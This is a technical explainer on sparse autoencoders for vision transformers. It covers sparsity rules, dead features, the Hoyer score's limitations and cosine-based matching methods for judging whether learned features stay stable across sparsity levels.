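# Stability of learned features across sparsity levels in sparse autoencoders for vision models

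## What does a sparse autoencoder learn from images, and what sets its sparsity?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network that rewrites an input as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a large learned set. Researchers use SAEs to study what other neural networks represent. They give the SAE the list of numbers that a trained model computes internally for an image or a text, and hope that each learned vector stands for one recognisable thing, such as a rabbit's ear, a shadow or a printed letter. Researchers developed most of the methods for language models in 2023 and 2024 and have since applied them to image models.

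A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so inspecting neurons one at a time explains little. A common hypothesis is that a model represents each concept as a direction in the space of its internal activations. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) states this hypothesis as three conditions: the directions far outnumber the dimensions, they are nearly perpendicular to one another, and each activation combines at most k of them. Researchers use SAEs to try to recover these directions, but they don't know k in advance and have to choose it. If a different choice produces different features, then a claim about what the model represents partly reflects the researcher's choice of k.

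### From image patches to a sparse code

Much of the work on images uses DINOv2, which was trained on images alone, and CLIP, which was trained on images paired with text descriptions. In the versions studied here, both are vision transformers. They divide an image into a grid of square patches and compute a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each patch at each layer. Another vector, the class token (CLS), represents the whole image. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) uses a DINOv2 model that divides each image into a 14 × 14 grid of patches and computes 768 numbers for each patch. One pass through the 1.28 million images of ImageNet, a standard photograph collection, therefore produces over 250 million activations.

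A standard SAE handles each of these activations as a separate training example. Its encoder multiplies the activation x by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives one number per learned vector, the pre-activation. A sparsity rule σ then sets most of these numbers to zero, and what remains is the code z. The decoder adds up the learned vectors with the code as weights:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

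Each column of the decoder matrix is an atom, and the atoms together form the dictionary. A feature is an atom together with the inputs that activate it. Training adjusts the matrices and biases to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

in which the first term measures the reconstruction error and the second, which some sparsity rules do without, penalises codes with too much in them. No labels enter, and neither term measures whether a feature makes sense to a person. Fel and colleagues point out that K-means clustering, principal component analysis and non-negative matrix factorisation solve the same reconstruction problem under other constraints. The SAE differs in that a trained encoder produces the code in one pass, without a search for the best code for each activation. That makes it fast enough for hundreds of millions of patches, at the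 risk of a code that is not the best available.

The loss also does not depend on where a patch lies in the image. Mencattini and colleagues prove that shuffling the patches leaves the loss unchanged, so training does not favor a feature that covers a whole object over one that covers scattered pieces of it.

In a small example, an image patch has the activation x = (3, 2, 0.5), and the autoencoder has four atoms: (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, −0.6, −0.8). The encoder scores each atom by its dot product with x, without biases, which gives pre-activations of 3, 2, 0.5 and −1.6. If the sparsity rule keeps only the largest (k = 1), the code is (3, 0, 0, 0), the reconstruction is (3, 0, 0) and the squared error is 2² + 0.5² = 4.25. If it keeps the largest two (k = 2), the code is (3, 2, 0, 0) and the error falls to 0.25. The second feature is therefore active on this patch only when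 k = 2, even though the patch and the weights are the same in both cases.

Training makes the difference larger because the reconstruction error corrects only the atoms in the code. At k = 1, the SAE can reduce its error on this patch only by turning the first atom towards x, a blend of two things that k = 2 would keep separate. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) reports this kind of blending in language models, and in toy models with known true features, when too few features are allowed to be active.

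### The five sparsity rules

The number of non-zero entries in a code is its L0, and the average L0 over many inputs is the usual measure of an SAE's sparsity level. A small L0 means a sparse code. Since L0 is a count, it has no useful gradient, and the oldest rule replaces it with something smoother. The encoder applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and the penalty S(z) is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values in the code:

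$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad S(z) = \lVert z \rVert_1$$

A larger λ leaves fewer active features, but it also lowers the values of those that stay active. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, call this shrinkage and illustrate it with a single feature whose correct value is 1. With λ = 1 the loss is (1 − z)² + z, which is smallest at z = 1/2. Shrinking the codes and lengthening the atoms to match also lowers the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, so researchers usually hold the atoms at length one.

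The Gated SAE from the same paper separates the question of whether a feature is active from the question of how strongly:

$$g = W_g x + c_g, \qquad m = W_m x + c_m, \qquad z_i = \begin{cases} \max(m_i, 0) & \text{if } g_i > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here g and m are two sets of pre-activations, each with its own matrix and bias. A feature is active when its g is positive, and m sets its magnitude. The L1 penalty applies only to g, so it no longer shrinks the magnitudes. On language models, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that this design needed about half as many active features for a comparable reconstruction.

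JumpReLU reaches a similar result with one threshold per feature. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, define it as

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(u) = u \cdot H(u - \theta)$$

where H is 0 below zero and 1 above. A pre-activation under its threshold θ becomes zero, and one above it passes through unchanged. The penalty here is λ times L0 itself. Because θ occurs only inside a step, the ordinary gradient for it is zero. The method estimates one from the pre-activations that fall within a narrow window around the threshold.

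TopK drops the sparsity penalty and trains on reconstruction error alone. The encoder keeps the k largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted it for language models because it sets L0 directly and avoids shrinkage. However, it gives a patch of blank sky as many features as a patch full of detail. To avoid this, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keep the n × k largest values across a batch of n inputs, so each input uses k features on average but can use more or fewer. On language data, some inputs used one feature and others more than 80.

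Applied to the example above, with a second and plainer patch (1, 0.3, 0.2) in the same batch, the rules give these codes:

| Rule and setting | Code of first patch | Code of second patch | Effect on sparsity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1, λ = 1 (lowest-loss code) | (2.5, 1.5, 0, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0, 0) | influences it |
| Gated, switch opens at 0.6 | (3, 2, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | influences it |
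| JumpReLU, all thresholds 0.6 | (3, 2, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | influences it |
| TopK, k = 2 | (3, 2, 0, 0) | (1, 0.3, 0, 0) | fixes it for every input |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | (3, 2, 0.5, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | fixes the batch average |

Gated and JumpReLU agree here because the Gated encoder is mathematically a JumpReLU encoder when its two matrices share their directions. In a real run, the researcher sets only λ, not the switch or the thresholds, and finds out the resulting L0 afterwards.

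The same penalty weight λ can produce different sparsity in different models, which matters for any comparison across sparsity levels. To get JumpReLU SAEs to about 16, 32 and 64 active features, Bussmann and colleagues used penalties of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on the larger Gemma 2 2B. For image models, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes a workaround for the ReLU rule, in which the L1 weight rises whenever a batch exceeds a target L0. Even then, changing λ alters the shrinkage as well as the number of active features, whereas with TopK a researcher can change k and nothing else.

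At test time, Bussmann and colleagues replace BatchTopK's per-batch cutoff with one global threshold, estimated from the smallest values kept in training batches, so that each code depends only on its own input. The average L0 can then drift on images unlike the training set. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which covers DINOv2 patches, instead recalculates the cutoff for every test batch. This keeps the average L0 at 32 but makes a patch's features depend on the other patches in its batch.

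### Dictionary size and dead features

Sparsity level, the number of atoms one input uses, is chosen separately from dictionary size, the total number of atoms. Researchers usually give dictionary size as a multiple of the activation's length, called the expansion factor. In vision work, this factor ranges from 5 in most of the experiments of Fel and colleagues (3,840 atoms for DINOv2) to 64 in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) (49,152 atoms). *From Flat to Hierarchical* uses 25. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) varies k and the expansion factor separately, which is necessary to separate their effects.

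Increasing either the dictionary size or k, the number of features active per input, lowers the reconstruction error, so one can stand in for the other. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every input perfectly with k = 1 by having a feature for each, but it would reveal no structure. The percentage of active features also depends on whether it is measured per patch or per image. *Metonymic Circuits* trains transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input, with k = 1,024. That is about 2% of the dictionary for a patch, but roughly 5% of the features are active somewhere in an average image, presumably because different patches use partly different features.

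An SAE can also have fewer usable atoms than its nominal size suggests, because some are dead features, which never activate on any input. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) attributes feature death under ReLU to a pre-activation that is always negative, under TopK to one that is never among the k largest, and under JumpReLU to one that stays below its threshold. A dead atom gets no gradient from the reconstruction error, so it ordinarily can't recover. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead features in language SAEs without countermeasures. They cut this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead atoms to reconstruct the error left by the live ones.

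In image models the problem ranges from negligible to severe. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) reports between 0 and 55 dead features in patch SAEs for DINOv3, a successor of DINOv2, and between 78 and 231 for SigLIP 2, a model of CLIP's type. It also reports 363 to 544 dense features, which are active on more than 1% of inputs. The SAEs released with an open-source toolkit in *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) are at the other extreme. In their ReLU SAE for CLIP's class token after layer 2, only about 1,250 of the 49,152 atoms (2.5%) were alive, and an average input activated 712 of them. An SAE has hardly separated anything if the average image activates more than half of its live features. Dead atoms also matter for stability, because a comparison that includes them partly compares directions that training never finished.

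### How many active features do images need?

The L0 values in vision research are often far above those for language. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, measured 300 to 700 active features per patch in ReLU SAEs on CLIP, against 20 to 50 per token for GPT-2. Patches at the centre of the image, where photographs tend to have their subject, used more than those at the edge. The *Prisma* paper puts the contrast at 500 or more per patch against 12 to 74 per token, at a similar share of variance explained. (Its heading speaks of higher sparsity, by which it means a higher L0, hence a less sparse code.)

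Joseph and colleagues offer four possible reasons in *Prisma*. Images may be denser in information than text. CLIP divides an image into about 50 patches, while GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens, so each patch carries more information. Patches and class tokens serve different functions at different depths. The training methods, borrowed from language research, may not suit images.

Their evaluation tables suggest that the last reason matters a good deal. Eleven of the twelve ReLU SAEs for CLIP patches explain 99% of the variance, but they use between 758 and 1,008 active features to do so. An activation in this model has only 768 dimensions, so 768 linearly independent feature directions can reconstruct any activation exactly. These eleven SAEs were trained with L1 coefficients between 10⁻¹² and 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is almost no penalty. The twelfth, at layer 10, was trained with a coefficient of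 10⁻⁴ and explains 72% of the variance with 89 active features.

*Prisma* reports both sparsity rules for the class token, which allows a more direct comparison. At the last layer, a TopK SAE with k = 64 explains 84% of the variance, while the ReLU SAE explains 65% with 386 active features. At least for the class token at that layer, the high L0 came more from the sparsity rule and its tuning than from the images. *Prisma* gives no such table for patches, but it reports features that still had several unrelated meanings at k = 64 and k = 128, and suggests that patches may need more active features. Vision SAEs with hundreds of active features can therefore reconstruct well, but it is unproven that they need that many.

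Other groups have used very different sparsity levels. The DINOv2 SAEs in *Massive Activations* average 32 active features out of 6,144. Fel and colleagues report an R² of 89.5% for a TopK SAE on DINOv2 with 2,000 atoms that is "90% sparse", which means about 200 active features if the percentage refers to zeros in the code. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on class tokens with k from 4 to 256 and a similarly wide range of λ, then trained image classifiers on the codes. Accuracy held up across a wide range of settings for DINOv2 but dropped for CLIP when the codes were very sparse. Because there is no agreed sparsity level, two studies of the same model can easily differ tenfold in L0, which raises the practical question of whether their features are comparable.

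### What it means for features to be stable

Two dictionaries for the same model can differ because of the random seed, which sets the starting weights and data order, or because of the sparsity level. Cross-seed stability is agreement between SAEs that differ only in seed. Fel and colleagues test it by training four times on the same data and varying only the seed. Cross-sparsity stability is agreement between SAEs trained at different values of k or L0. It is hard to interpret without a cross-seed figure for comparison. If two runs at k = 32 already differ in many features, a similar difference between k = 32 and k = 64 is no evidence that sparsity changed anything. Using the same seed at both levels does not solve this, because a shared starting point may make the dictionaries look more alike than independent runs would.

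Two dictionaries can agree in identity or in structure. Identity stability means that the same individual features appear in both dictionaries. Structural stability requires only that the features keep the same kind of shape, for instance the same Hoyer scores, which measure how far a vector concentrates its size in a few entries. Dictionaries can match in structure without sharing any features. For example, one with the atoms (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0) has the same structure as one with (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), since every atom has a single non-zero entry. But if every atom has a near-copy in the other dictionary, the shapes will match too.

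## What does the Hoyer score measure, and what does it miss?

The Hoyer score of a vector v with d entries is

$$H(v) = \frac{\sqrt{d} - \lVert v \rVert_1 / \lVert v \rVert_2}{\sqrt{d} - 1}$$

The L1 norm is the sum of the entries' absolute values, and the L2 norm is the vector's ordinary length. The L1 norm divided by the L2 norm is 1 if only one entry is non-zero and √d if all entries have the same size. The rest of the formula rescales this ratio so that the first case scores 1 and the second scores 0.

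The vector (3, 1, 0, 0), for example, has an L1 norm of 4 and an L2 norm of √10 ≈ 3.162, so the ratio is 1.265 and the score is (2 − 1.265)/(2 − 1) = 0.735. If m entries are equal and the others are zero, the ratio is √m, so one can read the squared ratio as an effective number of nonzero entries. For (3, 1, 0, 0) it is 1.6, which is between 1 and 2 because the second entry is nonzero but much smaller than the first.

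### Origin in matrix factorisation

The score comes from work on non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of non-negative data as the product of two non-negative tables. One table holds basis vectors, which correspond to an SAE's atoms, and the other holds the coefficients for adding them up. *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* (Hoyer, 2004) introduced a way to control the sparsity of either table directly. The user sets a target score, and after each training step the algorithm moves the vectors to the nearest non-negative ones with that score. SAE researchers instead compute the score after training.

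In Hoyer's experiments on photographs of faces, the learned basis vectors depended on whether he fixed the score of the basis vectors or of the coefficients. When he fixed the score of the basis vectors at 0.8, each one covered a small part of the face. When he fixed the score of the coefficients at 0.8 and left the basis vectors free, each basis vector covered the whole face, because few were in use and each had to represent more of the image. On patches of natural scenes, however, sparse coefficients (0.85) were enough to produce oriented edges and lines, where the unconstrained method had found only round blobs. Making a code sparser can therefore change the shape of the learned vectors, but how they change depends on the data.

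### Comparison with other sparsity measures

Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six requirements, four of which come from the economics of wealth inequality. Moving some magnitude from a larger entry to a smaller one, or adding the same amount to every entry, should lower the score. Multiplying all entries by a constant or repeating the whole vector should leave it unchanged. Appending zeros or enlarging an already dominant entry should raise it.

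Only the Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality, met all six requirements. The Hoyer score failed only the one on repetition, while L0 met only the two on rescaling and appended zeros. Because the Hoyer score fails on repetition, its scores are not directly comparable between vectors of different lengths, such as images of different sizes. A feature that fills one sixteenth of the image with equal values scores 0.857 on an 8 × 8 patch but 0.774 on a 32 × 32 image. Hurley and Rickard count the Hoyer score as meeting every requirement when the length is fixed.

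| Vector | L0 | L1/L2 | Hoyer score | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| (3, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.265 | 0.735 | 0.625 |
| (3, 1, 0.1, 0.1) | 4 | 1.327 | 0.673 | 0.571 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1.414 | 0.586 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the two zeros in (3, 1, 0, 0) with 0.1 doubles L0 but lowers the Hoyer score only from 0.735 to 0.673. L0 therefore suits codes, in which the sparsity rule produces exact zeros. It is useless for atoms because the entries of a trained atom are almost never exactly zero, so nearly every atom would have an L0 of d.

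The same property lets a vector with no zeros score high. One entry of 10 and 63 entries of 0.1 give 0.91, while 16 equal entries and 48 zeros give only 0.57. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) remarks that the score is "arguably measuring skewness, rather than sparsity", but uses it because rescaling a vector does not change the score. This is also convenient for SAEs, since an atom's length is arbitrary. *Using Underapproximations for Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2009) reports the score next to a standard sparsity indicator.

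### A high score does not prove that a feature is local

The Hoyer score does not depend on the order of the entries. On an 8 × 8 patch, an atom with four equal pixels and 60 zeros scores (8 − 2)/(8 − 1) = 0.857, whether the four pixels form a small square or sit in the four corners. Each pixel lies 0.7 pixels from the group's centre in the square and 4.9 in the corners, so a measure of distance can distinguish the two arrangements. Switching to another sparsity measure would not help, because Hurley and Rickard treat not depending on order as part of the definition of sparsity, and all fifteen of their measures have this property.

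In *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025) take Hoyer scores near 1 to indicate "spatially localized structured concepts". They compare standard SAEs (SAE-MLP), whose encoder and decoder are plain matrices, with a new design (SAE-FNO) that uses convolutions with weights learned in Fourier space. They train both directly on images.

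One of their experiments happens to show that a high score does not imply a local feature. Before training, they shuffled the pixel positions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, in the same random way for every image. On 8 × 8 patches with k = 10, the SAE-MLP explained 58.9% of the variance without the shuffle and 59.0% with it. This is expected, because a plain matrix contains no information about which pixels are neighbours. Reordering the entries of each atom to match the shuffle turns a dictionary for normal images into an equally good one for shuffled images. Every Hoyer score would stay the same, but atoms that had covered one small region would now consist of scattered pixels.

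Neighbouring pixels in ordinary photographs tend to vary together, so an atom with few large entries will often be local in practice. Tolooshams and colleagues also print pictures of their atoms, which are better evidence of locality than the Hoyer score, and many of the SAE-FNO's atoms look local.

### The score depends on the axes

The Hoyer score depends on the coordinates used to describe a vector. A rotation can take (1, 0, 0, 0) to (½, ½, ½, ½), which keeps its length at 1 but raises its L1 norm from 1 to 2 and lowers its Hoyer score from 1 to 0. A less artificial example is a wave that runs across a whole 64-pixel patch. It has many sizeable entries when described by its pixels, but only two non-zero entries when described by its frequencies, which gives a score of 0.94. Tolooshams and colleagues therefore convert the SAE-FNO's atoms from frequencies back to pixels before analysing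 them, because the comparison with the SAE-MLP would otherwise be meaningless.

Pixels are natural axes because each one is a place in the image, but the axes of a vision model's activations have no such meaning. Rotating all activations and atoms together leaves their dot products, the codes and the reconstruction error unchanged, but it changes the atoms' Hoyer scores. A Hoyer score on activations shows only whether the atoms line up with individual neurons, not whether a feature is simple, local or easy to interpret.

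Even pixel axes can differ between datasets. Tolooshams and colleagues left MNIST's handwritten digits unchanged but whitened the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet patches, removing the correlations between pixels by mixing each pixel with others. An atom with a single non-zero entry in the whitened patch would therefore cover more than one pixel of the original.

### Random noise does not score zero

A score of 0 requires all entries to have exactly the same size, which random numbers never do. If the entries come from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, their average absolute value is √(2/π) ≈ 0.798 standard deviations. The L1 norm is then about 0.798 × d standard deviations and the L2 norm about √d, so the ratio is about 0.798 × √d. Put into the formula, this gives

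$$H \approx \left(1 - \sqrt{2/\pi}\right)\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\sqrt{d}-1}$$

or about 0.23 for d = 64 and 0.21 for d = 768. As d grows, the value approaches 0.202. The Gini index has a baseline too, and a higher one, at about 0.41 for long vectors.

A feature can have more structure than noise and still score below this baseline. For example, a perfectly regular wave with one full cycle across an 8 × 8 patch scores between 0.09 and 0.17, depending on where the cycle starts. It scores lower than noise because its entries are more even in size.

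The baseline also affects the mean score of a dictionary. Atoms that start as random Gaussian vectors and die early keep a score close to 0.2, so the mean can differ between two sparsity levels if they have different numbers of dead atoms, even if the live features' scores stay the same.

### Atoms, activation maps and activity across images

A researcher can apply the formula to three different parts of a feature, and a high score means something different for each.

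An atom has one entry per input dimension. A high Hoyer score means that the atom is concentrated on a few pixels, or on a few neurons if the SAE is trained on activations. The sparsity level does not directly limit the score, because the sparsity rule applies to the code. For example, an SAE with k = 1 can have atoms in which every entry is large.

A feature's activation map has one entry per position in an image, for example 196 for a 14 × 14 grid of patches. A high Hoyer score means that the feature is active in few places. A low L0 does not guarantee this, because L0 counts how many features are active on one patch, not how many patches one feature is active on. Even if only one feature is active on each patch (k = 1), it could be the same feature on every patch that shows sky.

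A feature's activations across the dataset form a third vector, with one entry per image or patch. A high score for this vector means that the feature is rarely active. If a feature is active with equal strength on a share q of a large dataset, its score is about 1 − √q. The average share across features is L0/p, where p is the number of atoms in the dictionary, because counting activations by input or by feature gives the same total. With 32,000 atoms, raising k from 8 to 256 increases the average share from 0.025% to 0.8%, and the corresponding score falls from 0.98 to 0.91.

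That drop would occur even if both SAEs had identical atoms, so scores across images are a poor test of whether features keep their structure when k changes. An atom's own score changes only if training produces a different atom.

Two vision SAE papers report Hoyer scores for atoms, but for atoms of different kinds. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 atoms and k = 8 on 768-dimensional DINOv2 activations. The atoms scored slightly above the random baseline and far below 1, so they concluded that features are spread over many neurons. They give the baseline as 0.202, which is the limit for very long vectors. Random vectors with 768 dimensions score 0.21, so a small part of any excess over 0.202 is due to the formula's dependence on vector length.

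Fel and colleagues used entropy instead of the Hoyer score to describe where features are active. They averaged each feature's activation at every position over 1.4 million images and measured how evenly the average was spread. Most features had a fairly even spread. However, this measures whether a feature prefers fixed positions, not how large its active region is. A feature that is active on one patch per image, in a different place each time, has an even average even though its map in every image is as concentrated as possible.

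Even a perfect activation map shows only where a feature is active, which is not always where the relevant information lies. The same paper describes "Elsewhere" features, which are active on the patches around an animal but not on the animal itself. When the researchers hid random parts of the image, they found that the animal mattered most for the activation.

Tolooshams and colleagues define their score on the "flattened representation" of a concept, which could also describe an activation map, but in their captions they refer to the scores of learned concepts and atoms. The distinction matters because the SAE-FNO has a second sparsity setting, domain sparsity, which limits how many positions of a feature's map can be active. If the scores came from the maps, this setting alone could keep them steady as k changes. The paper measures activity across the dataset separately, as the share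 of all images and positions at which a feature is non-zero.

The SAE-FNO study cites *Into the Rabbit Hull* for the Hoyer score, but the scores in the two papers are not comparable. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, which studies DINOv2, a value near 1 would mean that an atom uses a single neuron. In the SAE-FNO study, it would mean that an atom uses a single pixel.

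## How can one tell whether two dictionaries contain the same features?

The atoms of a dictionary have no fixed order, so atom 12 of one SAE has no particular relation to atom 12 of another. Researchers therefore measure how similar every atom of one dictionary is to every atom of the other, then decide which atoms count as counterparts. The result depends on both the similarity measure and the rule for matching atoms.

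The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two atoms u and v:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert_2 \, \lVert v \rVert_2}$$

The cosine similarity of two atoms is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on the atoms' lengths.

The sign of an SAE atom matters because the codes are normally non-negative. If an atom adds an edge from light to dark, its negative adds an edge from dark to light. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) therefore keeps the sign for SAE atoms and ignores it only for principal components, whose sign is arbitrary. Some of the scores below ignore the sign for SAEs too, and would count the two edges as the same feature.

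### From a table of cosines to one score

Suppose that dictionaries A and B have three atoms each, with these cosines:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| A3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The mean best match is the average of the highest cosine in each row, here (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6)/3 = 0.767. Several atoms may share a partner, as A1 and A2 share B1 here. The score also depends on the direction of the comparison. The best matches for B's atoms are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, which average 0.6. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) traces this score to a 2022 report by Sharkey and colleagues, who used it to compare dictionaries of different sizes.

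One-to-one matching uses each atom once and looks for the pairing with the highest total. A1 keeps B1, so A2 has to take B2, and the mean falls to (0.9 + 0.3 + 0.6)/3 = 0.6. Three atoms allow only six pairings, but the number grows so fast with dictionary size that nobody could try them all. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without doing so. The stability score of Fel and colleagues in *Archetypal SAE* is the mean cosine under this pairing:

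$$\text{Stability}(D, D') = \max_{\pi} \frac{1}{p} \sum_{i=1}^{p} \left| \cos(d_i, d'_{\pi(i)}) \right|$$

Here p is the number of atoms and π runs over all one-to-one pairings. The original formula allows each matched atom to change sign, which is equivalent to taking the absolute value.

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) propose the Pairwise Dictionary Mean Correlation Coefficient (PW-MCC), adapted from research on independent component analysis. For two dictionaries of equal size, it is the same formula under another name. If the sizes differ, their general version pairs every atom in the smaller dictionary and leaves out the larger one's extra atoms. Brzozowski and Chung instead report a distance, 1 minus the mean signed cosine, so a lower value means closer agreement. The example would score 0.4.

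A third approach counts the atoms whose match has a cosine similarity above a threshold. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) compares three versions of this count. The first accepts any best match, the second builds one-to-one pairs starting with the highest cosine similarity, and the third accepts only atoms that are each other's best match (mutual nearest neighbours).

| Score | From A to B | From B to A |
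|---|---|---|
| Highest single cosine | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mean best match | 0.767 | 0.6 |
| Mean one-to-one match | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Share with a best match above 0.7 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Share with a one-to-one match above 0.7 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Share with a mutual nearest neighbour above 0.7 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The highest cosine similarity between any two atoms, one from each dictionary, is nearly useless as a summary because one shared atom is enough to bring it close to 1. Fel and colleagues report it as a looser measure than their stability score. For TopK SAEs on DINOv2, it was 0.993, while the stability score was 0.542.

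The choice between best match and one-to-one matching may matter less in practice than in this example. When *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) replaced best match with one-to-one matching, the two sets of matched features overlapped by 97.8%. However, that study compared dictionaries that differ by seed. Across sparsity levels, two features in one dictionary may correspond to a single feature in the other, as A1 and A2 do to B1, and then the choice matters.

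The threshold of 0.7 is a convention. Two atoms with a cosine of 0.7 are 46 degrees apart, and projecting one onto the other captures only 49% of its squared length. Song and colleagues matched features between two SAEs trained on a language model, used software to write an explanation of each feature, and had another language model rate how similar the matched features' explanations were, from 1 to 10. Pairs with cosines between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.12, and pairs between 0.58 and 1 averaged 8.28. Higher cosines go with more similar meanings, but the top group covers too wide a range to show whether 0.7 is a good threshold.

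### Counting the anchor features that reappear at another sparsity level

Tolooshams and colleagues use a threshold count, which they call identity consistency, to compare sparsity levels. Their anchor model is an SAE with k = 50, and they look for its features in SAEs with larger k. They first discard every feature that is active on fewer than 1% of the evaluation images, in the anchor model and in the comparison model alike, and scale the remaining atoms to length one. They then compute

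$$\text{Identity consistency} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{ref}}|} \sum_{d_i \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{ref}}} \mathbf{1}\left[ \max_{d_j \in \mathcal{D}_{(k)}} \text{sim}(d_i, d_j) > \tau \right]$$

where D_ref holds the anchor's remaining atoms, D_(k) holds those of the comparison model, and τ is typically 0.5 or 0.7. The bracket counts 1 if the best match exceeds τ and 0 otherwise. For SAE-MLP, the standard design with plain matrices, sim is the cosine with its sign.

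Each anchor feature is matched independently to its best counterpart, so the example above would score 2/3. A value of 100% would not prove that the comparison model has as many distinct features as the anchor, because many anchor features could share one match. It also would not show that the comparison model's other features existed at k = 50, because the score counts only anchor features.

The activity filter also has different effects at different sparsity levels. These SAEs have 1,000 atoms, so an average SAE-MLP feature is active on 5% of images at k = 50 and on 50% at k = 500. More features are therefore likely to pass the 1% filter as k rises. The anchor set stays the same, so each anchor has more candidates to match, which can raise its best-match score but cannot lower it. In a much larger dictionary, with 32,000 atoms and k = 8, the filter would remove nearly all features.

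### What random atoms would score

Two random vectors in d dimensions have an average cosine of 0, with a typical deviation of about 1/√d. The best of p random candidates is naturally much higher than a typical one, at roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln p}{d}}$$

In 768 dimensions, the formula gives an average highest cosine similarity by chance of 0.13 for 1,000 candidates and 0.16 for 32,000. In 64 dimensions, the size of a greyscale 8 × 8 patch, it gives 0.46 for 1,000 candidates. The formula overestimates these averages, and the true value in the 64-dimensional case is about 0.4.

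All these values are below 0.7, but they apply to atoms that point in every direction equally often. If trained atoms are concentrated in a few directions, the effective number of dimensions falls and the chance level rises. The chance level can be high when there are few dimensions. Song and colleagues trained SAEs with 80 atoms on synthetic data built from 800 known directions in 20 dimensions, and found a mean absolute cosine of 0.742 between the learned atoms and their matched true directions. But 80 random atoms would score about 0.67, because 800 directions in 20 dimensions nearly always include one close to any given atom.

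Researchers can also measure the chance level by training control SAEs. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, did this for DINOv2 and SigLIP. For one control, Li kept the atoms at their random starting directions and trained only the encoder. For another, Li trained the SAE on Gaussian noise with the same covariance as the real activations. Li used the controls to test the effect of removing a feature from the model, but the second would also suit cosine scores well. The noise has the same uneven spread as real activations but none of their other structure, so matches with features learned from it give a realistic estimate of chance.

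### Shifted copies of a pattern

The vectors (3, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 3, 1, 0) contain the same pattern one position apart, but their cosine is only 3/10 = 0.3. For an SAE-MLP, a low value is reasonable. Each of its atoms has a fixed position, so an atom for a stroke on the left cannot represent the same stroke on the right. An SAE-FNO, the design with convolutions learned in Fourier space, can use one atom anywhere in the image. Tolooshams and colleagues therefore compare SAE-FNO atoms at every horizontal and vertical shift and keep the highest similarity:

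$$\text{sim}_{\text{FNO}}(d_i, d_j) = \max_{\Delta x, \Delta y} \; d_i \cdot \text{shift}_{\Delta x, \Delta y}(d_j)$$

This suits how an SAE-FNO works, but it makes the SAE-FNO's identity consistency hard to compare with an SAE-MLP's. On an 8 × 8 patch, each atom counts in 64 positions, so 1,000 atoms supply up to 64,000 candidates. In 64 dimensions, that raises the result of the chance formula from 0.46 to 0.59, above the lower of the two thresholds. Neighbouring shifts of a smooth atom are nearly identical, so the real increase is probably smaller.

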